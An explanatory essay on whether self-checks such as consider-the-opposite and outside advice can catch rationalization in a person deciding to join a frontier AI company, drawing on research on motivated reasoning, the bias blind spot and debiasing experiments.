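# Self-checks against rationalizing a decision to work on risky AI

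## The decision, the suspicion and what a self-check can show

A self-check against rationalization is a procedure people use when they suspect they have argued themselves into a decision they wanted to make anyway. They might imagine that the decision has already failed and explain why, or ask someone who gains nothing from either answer. A person who thinks advanced AI could cause a catastrophe has an obvious use for such checks when offered a job at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind or another frontier AI company, meaning one that builds the most capable general AI models. Nearly all the evidence on whether the checks work comes from psychology and behavioural economics studies of quite different decisions.

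Many people who fear that AI could be catastrophic take jobs building it anyway. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned and accused both companies of gambling with people's lives. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, reported that two colleagues who stayed at Anthropic publicly agreed with parts of his account. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's work on alignment (getting AI systems to do what their developers intend), put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10 percent. Samuel Marks, who leads another research team there, wrote that more senior employees are more worried, and that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. Two people may not be representative, but more than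 1,300 employees of frontier companies had signed a letter in July calling for tools to slow automated AI development. Some of them presumably work at these companies because of the danger.

### The case for joining and the case against

The best case for joining a frontier AI company starts with access. The career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours makes this case in *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023, substantially revised in August 2024). Staff at these companies have stronger models, more computing power and better-placed collaborators than outside researchers, and some jobs directly address the risk: alignment research, protecting models from theft, and writing the rules for releasing a system. Such work can lower the risk even if the company as a whole raises it. A careful leading company may also influence its rivals. Anthropic published safety commitments in 2023, and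 OpenAI and Google DeepMind produced comparable documents within about a year. Employees also have some leverage. In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, Wiblin includes staff objections and public resignations among the forms of pressure that he thinks have achieved a remarkable amount for the effort spent. Curi (2026), in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, describes elite researchers leading a revolt within their own companies.

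The case against joining is that most jobs at these companies speed up the arrival of the systems the applicant fears. 80,000 Hours includes sales, fundraising and human resources as well as engineering, because all of them help the company succeed. It considers it a reasonable rule of thumb, though not a decisive one, to avoid work whose main effect is to speed up AI while nobody knows how to make the result safe. Safety research can have this effect too. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers, made models easier to control and arguably sped up the whole field. The company might also build the system that causes the catastrophe. Joining influences the employee as well, because the company selected their colleagues partly for their belief in it and the pay makes leaving hard. Government institutes, nonprofits and universities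 offer related work with fewer of these drawbacks. Coxon's objection went further. NDTV's *'AI Could Kill Us All By Decade-End'* quotes him calling the race a "hubristic gamble" that no private company should launch.

Informed people disagree about whether the case for taking these jobs is stronger than the case against, and much depends on the particular role and company, so someone can reasonably favor the case for. That conclusion is more suspect when they reach it with an offer in hand that brings a great deal of money, prestige and the chance to work on the most interesting machines in the field. 80,000 Hours lists financial and social incentives as a drawback of these jobs because they can make it harder to think objectively about risk. Incentives can also favor the case against. Someone whose friends all regard the companies as reckless would face their disapproval for joining, and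 might find the case against convincing partly for that reason.

### Rationalization and motivated reasoning

Rationalization means finding reasons for a conclusion one already favours from other motives, and believing that one holds it for those reasons. Schwitzgebel (2015), in *A theory of rationalization*, gives four conditions: the person believes a claim, tries to justify it, and comes to accept the justification as the rational ground of the belief, but the belief has very different causes.

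In *Rationalization in Moral and Philosophical Thought*, Schwitzgebel and Ellis (2016) explain that a "distorting factor" such as self-interest makes a person favour a conclusion and then biases the search for reasons. In their example, a newspaper seller gives Dana a $20 bill in change when he owed her $1. She walks away with it, thinking that a man who can't count change shouldn't be selling papers, that a couple of his papers were wet last week, and that almost everyone keeps the money in these situations. If she had seen someone else do this, she would have thought it plainly wrong. Dana isn't lying, since she accepts her reasons at least for the moment. It can also be proper to look for reasons after reaching a conclusion, as people with a trustworthy intuition do. Dana's reasoning went wrong because her wish to keep the $20 determined how good her reasons had to be.

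*The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (Kunda, 1990), a review of the psychological research, uses the wider term "motivated reasoning" for any reasoning affected by a wish about its outcome. The wish may be to get the right answer (an accuracy goal) or to get a particular answer (a directional goal). People with a directional goal search their memories for beliefs that support the answer they want, and combine those beliefs into new ones, without noticing how biased the search is. On Kunda's account, they reach that answer only if they can build a case for it that would persuade a dispassionate observer. This limit gives little protection to someone with an offer from an AI company, because a respectable case for accepting has already been published.

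Rationalization is directional motivated reasoning that ends in a justification the person mistakes for their own reason. It is hard to prove in a given case. As Kunda recounts, critics in the 1970s pointed out that a conclusion that looks self-serving might just be the one the person's earlier beliefs made plausible. For example, a researcher who has long held that safety work requires access to the best models will find the case for joining convincing regardless of the salary.

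### Why a rationalized conclusion can still be true

Someone who has rationalized a decision may still be right. Schwitzgebel notes in *What is "Rationalization"?* (2007) that a person can be rationalizing no matter how sound the justification is. Rejecting a claim merely because of where it came from is what philosophers call the genetic fallacy. *Why the genetic fallacy is not a fallacy* (Blog of the APA, 2021) gives the example of the Nazis' ban on smoking, which is no reason to doubt that smoking is harmful, since overwhelming independent evidence shows that it is.

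How a decision was reached is still some evidence of whether it is a good one. The essay *The Genetic Fallacy* gives the example of the chess computer Deep Blue. People who can't examine all the possible continuations trust its move because they trust the process that produced it. If they learned that the process was faulty, they would have less reason to play the move, though it might still be a good one.

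Invented numbers can illustrate how much discovering a motive should lower a researcher's confidence in her argument for joining. Suppose she starts at even odds that the argument is sound. With nothing at stake, she would find a sound argument convincing 90 percent of the time and an unsound one 30 percent of the time. Being convinced then raises the probability that the argument is sound to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.3), or 75 percent. If the salary makes her find even unsound arguments convincing 80 percent of the time, being convinced raises it only to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.8), or about 53 percent. If she would be convinced no matter what, it stays at 50 percent. It never falls below that, because a motive for believing something is not evidence that it is false. But she can no longer rely on her own conviction and has to re-examine the premises.

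She may even end up holding the same view for better reasons. Schwitzgebel and Ellis call this "basis shifting", in which someone starts with a biased opinion, investigates, and happens to find satisfactory reasons for it, which become its new basis. They accept that a claim to have done this is sometimes reasonable, though a rationalizer would be likely to make it too. They say rationalizing can lead to outright error, or to holding a warranted belief with more confidence than the evidence allows. They consider such overconfidence quite dangerous in a person who is about to do something morally questionable.

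### Mara's offer

An invented case makes the problem concrete. Mara is a researcher who thinks that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. A frontier AI company offers her $600,000 a year to help build its models. Half of this is equity, meaning shares in the company, which vests over four years: the shares become her own in stages as she stays. A nonprofit offers her $200,000. If the share price holds, the difference over four years comes to $1.6 million, and even without the shares the company would pay her $100,000 a year more. Mara decides that she ought to join the company, on four premises:

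1. Someone equally able would take the job if she refused it.
2. She would be more careful than that person.
3. This company is safer than its rivals.
4. She will leave if things go wrong.

Her first premise, the core of the replaceability argument, is that taking a harmful job changes little because someone else would do the same work. The argument concerns counterfactual impact, the difference between what happens if she takes the job and what would happen if she didn't. 80,000 Hours doesn't find it strong. An offer is some evidence that the company expects better work from Mara than from the runner-up, and if the work is harmful, doing it better causes more harm. High salaries and fast hiring suggest that the companies are short of talent, in which case an additional researcher increases the amount of work done. There is also a common-sense moral objection to doing harm oneself even when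 somebody else would have done it. The blog post *AI Company Employees Should Unionize*, on Astral Codex Ten, describes good AI researchers as nearly irreplaceable. If that is true of Mara, her first premise is false and she has more influence inside the company than she supposes.

The second premise is in tension with the first, which requires Mara and the runner-up to be interchangeable. Both premises could be true if the two are equally skilled but Mara is more cautious. But then she should be able to say how her caution would change the work and why an employer in a race would tolerate it. People also tend to overrate their good qualities, so she would probably believe the second premise even if it were false.

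Coxon attributed something like the third premise to Anthropic's staff, who he said believe that no one else will act responsibly and that they must therefore get there first. 80,000 Hours expects real differences between companies, but also expects shared commercial pressure to make them behave more alike. It advises applicants to judge companies more by the sacrifices they make than by their statements. The premise is also only comparative. Anthropic has a reputation as the cautious company, but Hubinger, who works there, says it has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence.

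The fourth is a prediction about what Mara will do once she has new colleagues and unvested shares. Such a prediction can come true. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his equity there would have vested. But he still held equity in OpenAI, and one resignation is little evidence of how often people keep such resolutions, partly because people who meant to leave but stayed rarely make the news.

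None of the four premises is absurd, which is part of the difficulty. Schwitzgebel and Ellis observe that slight biases on many questions can add up to a very different position. If each of Mara's premises deserved a probability of 60 percent and she gave each 75, no single estimate would look badly inflated. But if her argument needs all four premises and they are independent, she would put the chance that they all hold at 32 percent instead of 13.

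Schwitzgebel and Ellis offer two diagnostic questions. The first is whether Mara would be just as confident if her reasons were unavailable. Suppose the company tells her that it has no other candidate of her standard, which removes her first premise. If she replies that the company then needs a careful person all the more, and feels as sure as before, her conclusion didn't depend on that premise. The second question is whether she would think her reasons sufficient if she didn't want the job. Schwitzgebel and Ellis treat the answers as symptoms of rationalization, not as its definition, because even a strongly motivated reasoner may give up when she finds no plausible justification, and may sometimes find a good one.

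### What a check can do, and what would count as working

A check might detect a bias, correct a judgment or remove the pressure. Mara would detect a bias by finding out that the money has affected her view of the four premises. She would correct her judgment by bringing it closer to what the evidence supports. She would remove the pressure by changing the situation so that she has less at stake in her answer, for instance by pledging her equity to charity.

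Success at one of these doesn't guarantee success at the others. Mara could learn that she is biased without learning by how much, and then adjust too little or too much. She could write down the best objections to her plan and reach a better estimate without discovering whether the salary had swayed her. Pledging the equity would weaken one influence on her later decisions, but the prestige and the interesting work could still sway her, and the pledge wouldn't fix any flaws in the argument she had already made.

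A check works if it brings judgments closer to a known right answer. Lower confidence is not enough. If Mara goes from 80 to 60 percent sure that she should join, her judgment has improved if joining is a mistake but worsened otherwise. A procedure that made people doubt all their conclusions equally would not help them tell the good ones from the bad.

Some experiments that Kunda reviews distinguish accuracy from mere caution. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist, studied the tendency to explain people's behaviour by their character when their circumstances explain it better. In a 1985 experiment, participants who expected to justify their judgments drew weaker conclusions about a person's character when they knew that the person had had little choice about how to act, but not when the person had had a free choice. General caution would have weakened both judgments. In a 1987 study by Tetlock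 and Kim, participants predicted how other people would answer a personality test, and the researchers compared the predictions with the real answers. Those who expected to justify themselves predicted more accurately and were less overconfident. But in a 1989 experiment by Tetlock and Boettger, people with the same expectation thought harder and yet judged worse, because they were more inclined to let useless information dilute their predictions, so greater effort doesn't guarantee better judgment.

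The participants in these experiments had no reason to prefer one answer to another, whereas Mara has $1.6 million at stake. Nobody knows the correct answer to whether she should take the job, so any evidence that a check would help her has to come from questions with known answers, together with some reason to think the benefit carries over to a decision like hers.

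## Why looking inward does not reveal one's own bias

Mara's simplest check is to ask herself whether the money is affecting her judgment. If she searches her thoughts honestly and finds only arguments about AI risk, she may conclude that the salary played no part. Psychologists call it the introspection illusion when people treat not feeling a motive as evidence that they didn't have one.

### An employee who doesn't notice his equity

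In November 2025 Joe Carlsmith, who had led research on AI risk at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, announced that he was joining Anthropic to help design the character of its Claude models. A commenter asked why he felt comfortable taking equity, since he could lose a lot of money if he judged further training unsafe. Carlsmith agreed that the conflict of interest was real and said he would accept the equity for now.

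Another Anthropic employee who holds equity thought that it didn't affect his decisions much, and that the good he could do with the money made it worth having. When he argued inside the company for things that would cost it money, he didn't notice the equity influencing him, and he wasn't sure he had ever thought about it then. A commenter replied that people aren't aware of everything that influences them, so not thinking about a loss is poor evidence that it has no effect.

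The employee accepted that outsiders should find this risk plausible, and pointed out that he had given other reasons too. He still thought his view of himself was justified, though he didn't expect strangers to share it. He listed other sources of bias: his social environment, his stable and high-status job, his fear of saying something wrong or hurting people's feelings, and the attraction of being in the know. He felt "quite sure" that the equity contributed only a tiny fraction of his total bias.

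He may be right. He argues for commercially costly measures, which is better evidence than the absence of a thought about his equity, because someone who only cared about his equity wouldn't do that. But it doesn't show whether he would have argued for more such measures, or argued harder, if he had owned no shares. His ranking of social pressure above equity has a similar weakness. Social pressure often comes with a feeling, such as the awkwardness of contradicting a colleague, whereas an interest in the share price might come with none. Someone who compared the two by how they feel would rank social pressure higher even if equity influenced them more.

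### The bias blind spot

The bias blind spot is the tendency to see bias in other people more readily than in oneself. In *The Bias Blind Spot* (2002), Pronin, Lin and Ross gave 24 Stanford students descriptions of eight biases. One was letting self-interest affect one's view of the greater good, the bias Mara has most reason to worry about. Asked to rate susceptibility on a nine-point scale, the students gave themselves an average of 5.31 and the average American 6.75. When another 30 students compared themselves with their classmates, the gap was only 0.8 points and was statistically reliable for only four of the eight biases. Travellers at San Francisco's airport also rated themselves as less biased than the people around them.

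In a further study, 91 students compared themselves with other Stanford students on traits such as dependability and selfishness, and 79 rated themselves better than average overall. They then read that most people overrate themselves on such traits, and said how an objective measure would rate them. Only 19 of the 79 admitted that they had been too generous. Any one of the others might have been right, but such a large majority can't all be better than the typical student.

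The experiment closest to the employee's claim used 20 pairs of students, who took a bogus test of "social intelligence". The researchers told one member of each pair, chosen at random, that they had done well and the other that they had done badly. In 15 of the pairs, the student with the good score thought the test more valid than their partner did. The students in those pairs then rated, from 1 to 7, how much each person's score had influenced that person's opinion of the test. They gave their partners 4.30 on average and themselves 3.57. So they saw some bias in themselves, but less than in their partners. The experiment was very small, and the difference was no longer statistically reliable when the question asked about a "self-protective" tendency instead of the score's influence.

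The main findings have held up in larger samples. *Agency and self-other asymmetries in perceived bias and shortcomings* (Chandrashekar, Yeung and colleagues, 2021) reports preregistered replications of the rating studies with 969 people in Hong Kong and the United States. It did not repeat the experiment with pairs. The gap between people's ratings of themselves and of others averaged one standard deviation, which is large for psychology. In the largest sample, 82 percent denied having overrated themselves, even after reading about the tendency to do so.

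Pronin and colleagues found that people did not rate themselves more favorably than others on procrastination, fear of public speaking or underestimating how long a task will take. They thought this was because people can't help noticing these failings. With more participants, Chandrashekar and colleagues found that people do flatter themselves on these failings, but only about a third as much as on biases that are harder to notice. Visible evidence may therefore make people more candid about their faults, though not fully candid. But the biases that are hard to notice also tend to be more embarrassing, which could explain some of the difference.

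### Whether intelligence helps

Mara might hope that her training as a researcher protects her. *Cognitive sophistication does not attenuate the bias blind spot* (West, Meserve and Stanovich, 2012) tested this hope with biases from the study of reasoning, such as judging a decision by how it turned out. Participants reported their scores on the SAT, an American college entrance test, and completed measures of reflective and open-minded thinking. People who scored higher had, if anything, slightly larger blind spots. People without a blind spot were no better than others at avoiding the biases.

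West and colleagues say that most biases are weaker in people of higher ability. The bias blind spot is an exception because it concerns what people believe about their own biases. Some readers took this exception to mean that clever people are more biased. A magazine article by Lehrer made this mistake, and a commenter corrected it in *The New Yorker article on cognitive biases*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong.

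Later studies disagree about whether ability makes the blind spot slightly larger, but none found that it offers much protection. Scopelliti, Morewedge and colleagues (2015), in *Bias Blind Spot*, built a questionnaire on 14 biases and gave it to 661 people. About 85 percent showed a blind spot, and one person showed a clear tendency in the opposite direction. Among 100 of the participants who took six tests of decision-making skill, the size of the blind spot had no reliable connection with that skill. Its correlations with SAT scores were close to zero, and people who did well on puzzles with a tempting wrong answer had somewhat smaller blind spots. Mandel, Collins and colleagues (2022), in *Hypothesized drivers of the bias blind spot*, replaced self-reported SAT scores with an ability test and found that abler people had larger blind spots. The correlation was 0.20, which accounts for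 about 4 percent of the variation between people.

Mandel and colleagues also measured six biases in 404 people and compared the results with what those people believed about themselves. People who claimed to be less susceptible than others were right only about the halo effect, in which one attractive quality improves a person's whole image. For the other five biases, how much less susceptible people thought they were did not predict how biased they were. If the same holds for the effect of money on beliefs about AI, Mara can learn very little about her susceptibility from her own opinion of it, whether or not that opinion is flattering.

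### Why people might miss their own bias

The usual explanation is that people judge themselves by their thoughts and others by their behaviour. Scopelliti and colleagues give the example of someone who finds Rodger attractive and thinks he speaks well. She can't remember his looks affecting her opinion of his speaking, so she considers herself unbiased. When Joan praises Rodger's speaking, the same person can't inspect Joan's thoughts, so she guesses that Joan is attracted to him. Pronin (2007) adds that people assume they perceive reality directly, so they infer that anyone who sees things differently must be biased.

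Mandel and colleagues found only weak support for the introspection explanation. Their participants said they relied more on how people generally behave than on looking into anyone's mind, even when judging themselves. Reliance on introspection explained only about 1 percent of the variation in the blind spot. The researchers prefer a more mundane explanation. Participants read in the questionnaire that people in general show a certain tendency, so they may simply repeat this when asked about the average person. They read nothing comparable about themselves. If this is the main cause, the blind spot may have few consequences outside the laboratory.

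This is a serious objection to the questionnaires, but it is less of a problem for the case against introspection. That case doesn't require Mara to think she is less biased than other people, only that a bias could affect her without her noticing. The experiment with pairs, though small, is better evidence of that because the scores were random and participants judged one particular partner instead of an average person. Mandel and colleagues' own comparison of people's actual biases with their beliefs about them also supports this.

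### From unseen bias to the design of a check

The argument against relying on introspection has three steps:

1. Biases work largely unseen.
2. Therefore a sincere feeling of impartiality proves little.
3. Therefore a check should not end in a question about how one feels.

The evidence supports the first step if "largely" allows for exceptions. The students with bogus scores reported some influence, and many people have caught themselves wanting an argument to succeed. No study here measured how well someone deciding whether to build AI can notice a salary's effect on that decision.

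The second step depends on how many biased people feel impartial. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an offer sways 100 applicants and leaves another 100 unaffected, and that 85 of the swayed and 95 of the unaffected feel impartial. Then 85 of the 180 who feel impartial, or 47 percent, have been swayed, compared with 50 percent of all applicants. Feeling impartial is therefore almost no evidence of being impartial. But of the 20 who do feel a pull, 15 have been swayed, or 75 percent. So looking inward is still worthwhile for Mara, provided she takes any pull she feels seriously and doesn't treat its absence as proof that she is unbiased. The commenter was making this point to the Anthropic employee, and it doesn't imply that the equity had influenced him.

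The third step rules out more than the question "Am I biased?" Even if Mara asks Schwitzgebel and Ellis's question, whether her reasons would suffice if she didn't want the job, she may only consult the same feeling of conviction. A better check would produce something that she or someone else can inspect. She could write down why she thinks an equally able person would take the job, then ask the company how long the post has been open and how many candidates reached the final round. The answers might contradict her however convinced she feels. The students who read about overrating themselves showed that it would not be enough to tell her about the bias and ask her to be careful.

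### Whether the checks undermine themselves

If Mara can't trust herself to notice her own bias, it seems odd for her to run the checks herself. She could imagine that her decision had failed and think only of failures that are easy to prevent. She could look for objections and stop at the weak ones. If this reassured her, she might become more confident without having any better reason to be.

Part of the reply is that the argument casts doubt on only one source of evidence, Mara's feeling of impartiality. People can find mistakes in their own arithmetic because the answer doesn't depend on how they feel about it. Some of Mara's premises are like this to a degree. Whether the company had a strong runner-up is a matter of fact, but it is much less clear whether Mara would be more careful than the runner-up, which leaves more room for wishful thinking.

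Some checks also leave a record outside her mind. Writing in January that she will leave if the company drops a particular safety commitment makes it hard for her to remember a vaguer promise in June. Other checks rely on someone else's judgment. A friend who finds her second premise absurd will do so however sincere she feels. Giving up a financial stake doesn't require her to detect any bias.

These checks still depend on Mara. She chooses the friend, words the promise, and decides whether the event she described has happened and how much weight to give the friend's advice. Scopelliti and colleagues asked 178 people to guess the weights of 30 household objects, showed them another person's guess for each, and let them revise. People with larger bias blind spots moved less toward the advice. The effect was small, but it suggests that the people who most need an outside opinion may use it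 least. The objection therefore succeeds against a check that ends with Mara feeling satisfied, but it is weaker against checks that leave her less freedom to reinterpret the result.

### People who turn the job down

The argument applies equally to people who decline such jobs. Someone who refuses Mara's offer may sincerely believe she refused on principle, when her real reason was that she feared losing her friends' respect or liked thinking of herself as someone who can't be bought. Her feeling of integrity is as weak as evidence of her motives as the employee's feeling that his equity doesn't matter is of his. One commenter on Carlsmith's post wanted employees to have an explicit plan for dealing with the influence of the people around them, and added that the same applied to AI pessimists.

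Pronin and colleagues cite earlier research in which people exaggerated how far self-interest drives others, which gives critics of the companies another reason for caution. An outsider may overestimate how much equity influences an Anthropic employee while the employee underestimates it, and each will think the other's estimate is biased.

The pressures to join and to refuse may not be equally strong. Mara has a large sum to gain by joining, and may or may not have friends who would disapprove. The same commenter thought it reasonable to hold people to a higher standard when their company's product has a double-digit chance of destroying the world. The potential harm is a reason to examine a decision to join more closely, but it isn't evidence that people who join are more biased. A mistaken refusal could also do harm if Mara's work would have made the systems safer, so she needs to apply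 the same checks if she is inclined to refuse.

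## Consider-the-opposite: arguing against one's own conclusion

Consider-the-opposite means deliberately producing reasons why one's current judgment could be wrong. For example, Mara might believe that an equally able person would take the job if she refused it. She would write down why this might be false, then decide again how probable it is. She doesn't have to accept the reasons she writes down. A premortem is similar but starts by assuming the whole decision has failed, whereas consider-the-opposite can be used on a single premise.

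### Why it differs from trying to be fair

Consider-the-opposite gives Mara a task with a visible result. After twenty minutes, she can see whether she has written down a serious objection. Resolving to weigh the arguments fairly gives her nothing to change if she already feels impartial, as biased people often do.

Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984), in *Considering the opposite*, compared the two approaches in two experiments. They suspected that many biases arise because people fail to think of possibilities that conflict with their current beliefs, an idea they trace back to Francis Bacon. If so, good intentions won't help unless they bring those possibilities to mind. One experiment was about how people with opinions on capital punishment assess new evidence about it. People tend to accept evidence for their own side and find fault with evidence against it. The other was about how people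 test a guess about someone's personality, which they tend to do by looking for signs that the guess is correct.

The researchers prompted people to consider the opposite either by telling them to do so or by giving them materials that made the opposite possibility more noticeable. They told a comparison group to be as fair and unbiased as possible, in an instruction that included the words "weigh all the evidence in a fair and impartial manner" (quoted in Stark and Milyavsky, 2019, *Towards a Better Understanding of Lawyers’ Judgmental Biases in Client Representation*). In both experiments, considering the opposite corrected the bias more than the fairness instruction did.

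This comparison helps to rule out the explanation that participants gave whatever answers they thought the researchers wanted. The request to be fair made the researchers' wishes more obvious, so it should have worked better if people were only trying to please. The use of altered materials also suggests that people benefit from having the other possibility in mind, however it got there.

A more recent experiment on law students also found that a reminder to be neutral achieved little. In *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention*, Spamann (2020) reported on 391 students who were randomly assigned roles in a mock Supreme Court argument about insider trading and then predicted who would win the real case. More than half of those who had argued for the government predicted that it would win, compared with fewer than 20 percent of those who had argued against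 it. Most of the students had known their role for 40 minutes or less. In two of the six semesters, half the students first read a reminder that they had been advocates and should now answer as a "neutral, sober observer", but it had no detectable effect.

Paying people to be accurate may not help much either. Stark and Milyavsky describe an experiment in which students could earn 100 euros by correctly predicting a court's ruling, and they still favoured the side they had played. The students presumably wanted the right answer, but that didn't give them the other side's arguments.

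### Arguing against a number

Some of the clearest tests of consider-the-opposite involve anchoring, the tendency to keep an estimate too close to a number one has just seen. One common explanation is that the number brings to mind facts that fit it, so thinking of facts that don't fit should weaken its influence. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer (2000) found that experts who listed arguments against a number were less swayed by it. In a second study, the effects of the anchor and the counterarguments were additive, which suggests that counterarguments offset an anchor's influence without eliminating it.

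Nagtegaal, Tummers and colleagues (2020), in *Designing to Debias*, tested a quick version of the procedure in an online survey of 1,221 public managers and employees in the United Kingdom. Participants saw either a low or a high number and then set a deadline for answering emails from citizens. Those who saw the low number set an average deadline of 3.7 days, and those who saw the high number set one of 23.7 days. Other participants first gave two reasons why the number was too low or too high. Their averages were 5.2 and 19 days, so the gap shrank from 20 days to about 14. When participants rated an employee's performance out of 100, giving two reasons narrowed the gap from about 19 points to 10.

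The effect of giving two reasons ranged from small to large, depending on the task and on who was answering. Arguing against the high number significantly changed the deadlines set by other employees but not those set by managers, possibly because managers had already discounted it. The pattern was reversed for the low performance rating. The researchers hadn't predicted these differences and had too few people in each group to detect small effects. The results are therefore a reason to expect the procedure to work unevenly, but they don't reliably show who will benefit.

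Participants in the survey also learned whether the number was too high or too low, and only had to give reasons. Some may have changed their answers because of that hint rather than the reasons they came up with. Nobody can tell Mara that her first premise is false, but she knows which answer the salary would bias her toward and can argue against it.

### Litigants who listed their own weaknesses

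Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997), in *Creating Convergence*, studied people who stood to gain from one side of a dispute. This is closer to Mara's situation than the anchoring studies, whose participants had no reason to hope that the number was right. The researchers paired up 98 business students and randomly chose one member of each pair to be the plaintiff, who was seeking $100,000 in a lawsuit over a collision between a car and a motorcycle. Both students read the same 27 pages about the case and predicted how much a judge who had read the same material would award. They then had 30 minutes to settle, with legal fees rising every five minutes. The outcome affected their grades in a negotiation class, and they could also earn a reward for an accurate prediction.

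Before predicting the award, the students in 23 of the 49 pairs read that people in disputes often overlook weaknesses in their own case and are then surprised by the ruling. The researchers asked them to think carefully about those weaknesses and list them. In these pairs, plaintiffs predicted an award $4,676 higher than defendants did, on average, compared with $21,783 higher in the other pairs. The lists also seem to have helped pairs settle and cut their legal costs by about half. Of the pairs that made lists, 96 percent settled, compared with 65 percent of the rest.

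In an earlier experiment with the same case, Babcock and Loewenstein told the disputants that people in their position make self-serving predictions, but the warning changed neither their predictions nor the rate of settlement. The disputants expected their opponents to show the bias but seemed to think they were immune themselves, much as the bias blind spot would suggest.

The successful prompt may also have included information about the bias. In Stark and Milyavsky's copy of the original materials, the request for weaknesses follows a paragraph warning that plaintiffs' answers are typically $20,000 higher than defendants'. Since information alone had failed, listing weaknesses probably accounted for most of the effect, but it might have had a smaller effect without the warning.

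The estimate is also imprecise, because only 23 pairs made lists. The true average gap for such pairs could have been zero or as much as about $16,000. And a smaller average gap doesn't mean that each student predicted well. The lists largely removed the consistent difference between the two sides, which must have come from the roles because they were assigned by chance. But many pairs still disagreed, with the defendant now about as likely as the plaintiff to make the higher prediction. The article doesn't report whether the lists also brought the students' predictions closer to the judge's award of $30,560.

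Stark and Milyavsky later gave an updated version of the case to 468 students at twelve American law schools, who acted as lawyers for one side. They kept most of the original prompt, including the general warning about bias, but removed a sentence they thought too suggestive. As before, listing weaknesses reduced the bias in the students' predictions of the judge's award, but their opinions of a fair settlement still favoured their own clients.

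Mara has to make both kinds of judgment. She can compare her prediction about whether someone else would take the job with what companies do when candidates refuse. But whether she ought to join depends partly on how to weigh a risk to other people against the good she might do, and no later event will settle that for her. The students' experience suggests that she might become more realistic about the runner-up but remain just as sure that accepting is right. The students may have responded this way because they could win a prize for predicting the award accurately, whereas nobody could check their opinions about fairness.

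The most discouraging result is that researchers who studied working lawyers' predictions about their own cases couldn't reproduce the success of the business school experiment, as Stark and Milyavsky report. The researchers suggested that lawyers resist correction more in real cases because they are more invested in them. That is only a guess, because real cases differ from a classroom exercise in many other ways. If it is right, someone with $1.6 million at stake may also resist correction more.

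Some evidence points in the other direction. Stark and Milyavsky cite a 1985 study by Hoch in which business students predicted how many job offers they would receive and when. Thinking of reasons their predictions might be wrong made the students less overconfident. They must have cared a good deal about those offers, but they were hoping to receive them, not trying to justify accepting one that troubled them.

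### Whether a long list backfires

People who recommend consider-the-opposite often add that the list of opposing reasons should be short. *When Debiasing Backfires* (Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker, 2002) claims that a long list can strengthen a belief, because people find the later reasons hard to think of and conclude that there can't be many. Nagtegaal and colleagues asked for only two reasons because of this claim.

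Sanna and colleagues tested this on hindsight bias, the tendency to see an event as more predictable once you know how it turned out. In their first experiment, 56 students read about a war in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Some were told who had won and then asked to list either two or ten ways the other side could have won. Students who didn't know the outcome gave the side they were judging a 55 percent chance of winning on average. Those asked for two ways gave the loser a 45 percent chance, which was not reliably different. Those asked for ten listed fewer than seven on average and gave the loser only a 24 percent chance.

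A second experiment, with 79 students, added a group who knew the outcome but made no list. This time the students estimated what chance they would have given the winner if they hadn't known the result:

| What the students knew and did | Average chance given to the winner |
|---|---|
| Didn't know the outcome | 48% |
| Knew it and made no list | 58% |
| Knew it and tried to list two alternatives | 54% |
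| Knew it and tried to list ten alternatives | 68% |

The students who had to list ten alternatives found the task harder, and the harder students found it, the more likely they thought the actual outcome had been. This fits the proposed explanation. But the experiment provides little evidence that short lists help. Listing two alternatives lowered the estimate by only four points compared with making no list, a difference that could easily be chance. Nagtegaal and colleagues overstate this result when they cite the paper as showing that listing two reasons reduces hindsight bias.

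There are also serious doubts about the data. Lawrence Sanna later retracted several articles amid suspicions of fraud. Retraction Watch counted eight in 2013, while a search of Web of Science found five retraction notices. *When Debiasing Backfires* does not appear to be one of the retracted articles. In *Aber bitte ohne Sanna*, a 2021 post on Replicability-Index, the psychologist Uli Schimmack treated it as unretracted but advised researchers not to rely on it. All nine effects he examined from Sanna's papers in this area exceeded one standard deviation, far larger than the effects other researchers usually obtained.

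Norbert Schwarz, a co-author of the paper, replied under the post. He had helped plan the experiments but wasn't present when Sanna ran them. He saw no reason to think the pattern wouldn't replicate, since it agrees with many other studies, and said the theory doesn't predict how large the effect should be in a given case. That is a fair point about the theory, but it doesn't explain why Sanna in particular kept finding such large effects. Those large effects don't prove that anything was wrong with this paper, but together with the retractions they are a good reason not to base advice on it alone.

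The paper's explanation might still be right, because other researchers have found the same process at work. Psychologists call it the ease-of-retrieval effect, in which people judge by how easily examples come to mind rather than by how many they find. In the best-known demonstration, published by Schwarz and colleagues in 1991, people who had to recall twelve times they had been assertive rated themselves as less assertive than people who had to recall six.

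Groncki, Beaudry and Sauer (2021) repeated that demonstration with 661 people and found no effect. They also looked for ease-of-retrieval effects in three studies of eyewitnesses, one of which varied how many reasons people gave for identifying a suspect. The number of reasons or memories they asked for didn't affect people's confidence. In three of the four studies, people asked to list more did find the task harder, as the theory requires, but they didn't draw the expected conclusion from the difficulty.

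Weingarten and Hutchinson's (2018) large review, *Does Ease Mediate the Ease-of-Retrieval Effect?*, had been more favourable. It combined 263 studies and found a medium-sized effect. They estimated that publication bias, the tendency for successful experiments to be published more often than failed ones, had inflated the effect by up to a third. Even in the standard experiments, the feeling of ease explained only a third to a half of the effect, so something else must also have contributed.

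Schimmack disputes this estimate in Replicability-Index's *Why Are Ease of Retrieval Effects so Hard to Replicate?* He argues that the review gave too much weight to tiny samples. Seven of its data points came from fewer than ten people each, and six of those came from a single unpublished dissertation on children, which the review had split into separate results. When he gave larger studies more weight and allowed for publication bias, the average effect was close to zero. He found a similar result in his own collection of published studies. He also cites Yeager and colleagues (2019), who repeated the assertiveness experiment with 1,325 people and found no significant effect.

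Schimmack's analysis is a blog post that hasn't been peer reviewed, and he accepts that a few versions of the effect may be real. But the two large failed replications don't depend on his statistics, and they make the original demonstration hard to believe. Neither tested lists of counter-reasons, so a long list could still backfire, though there is currently no good evidence that it does.

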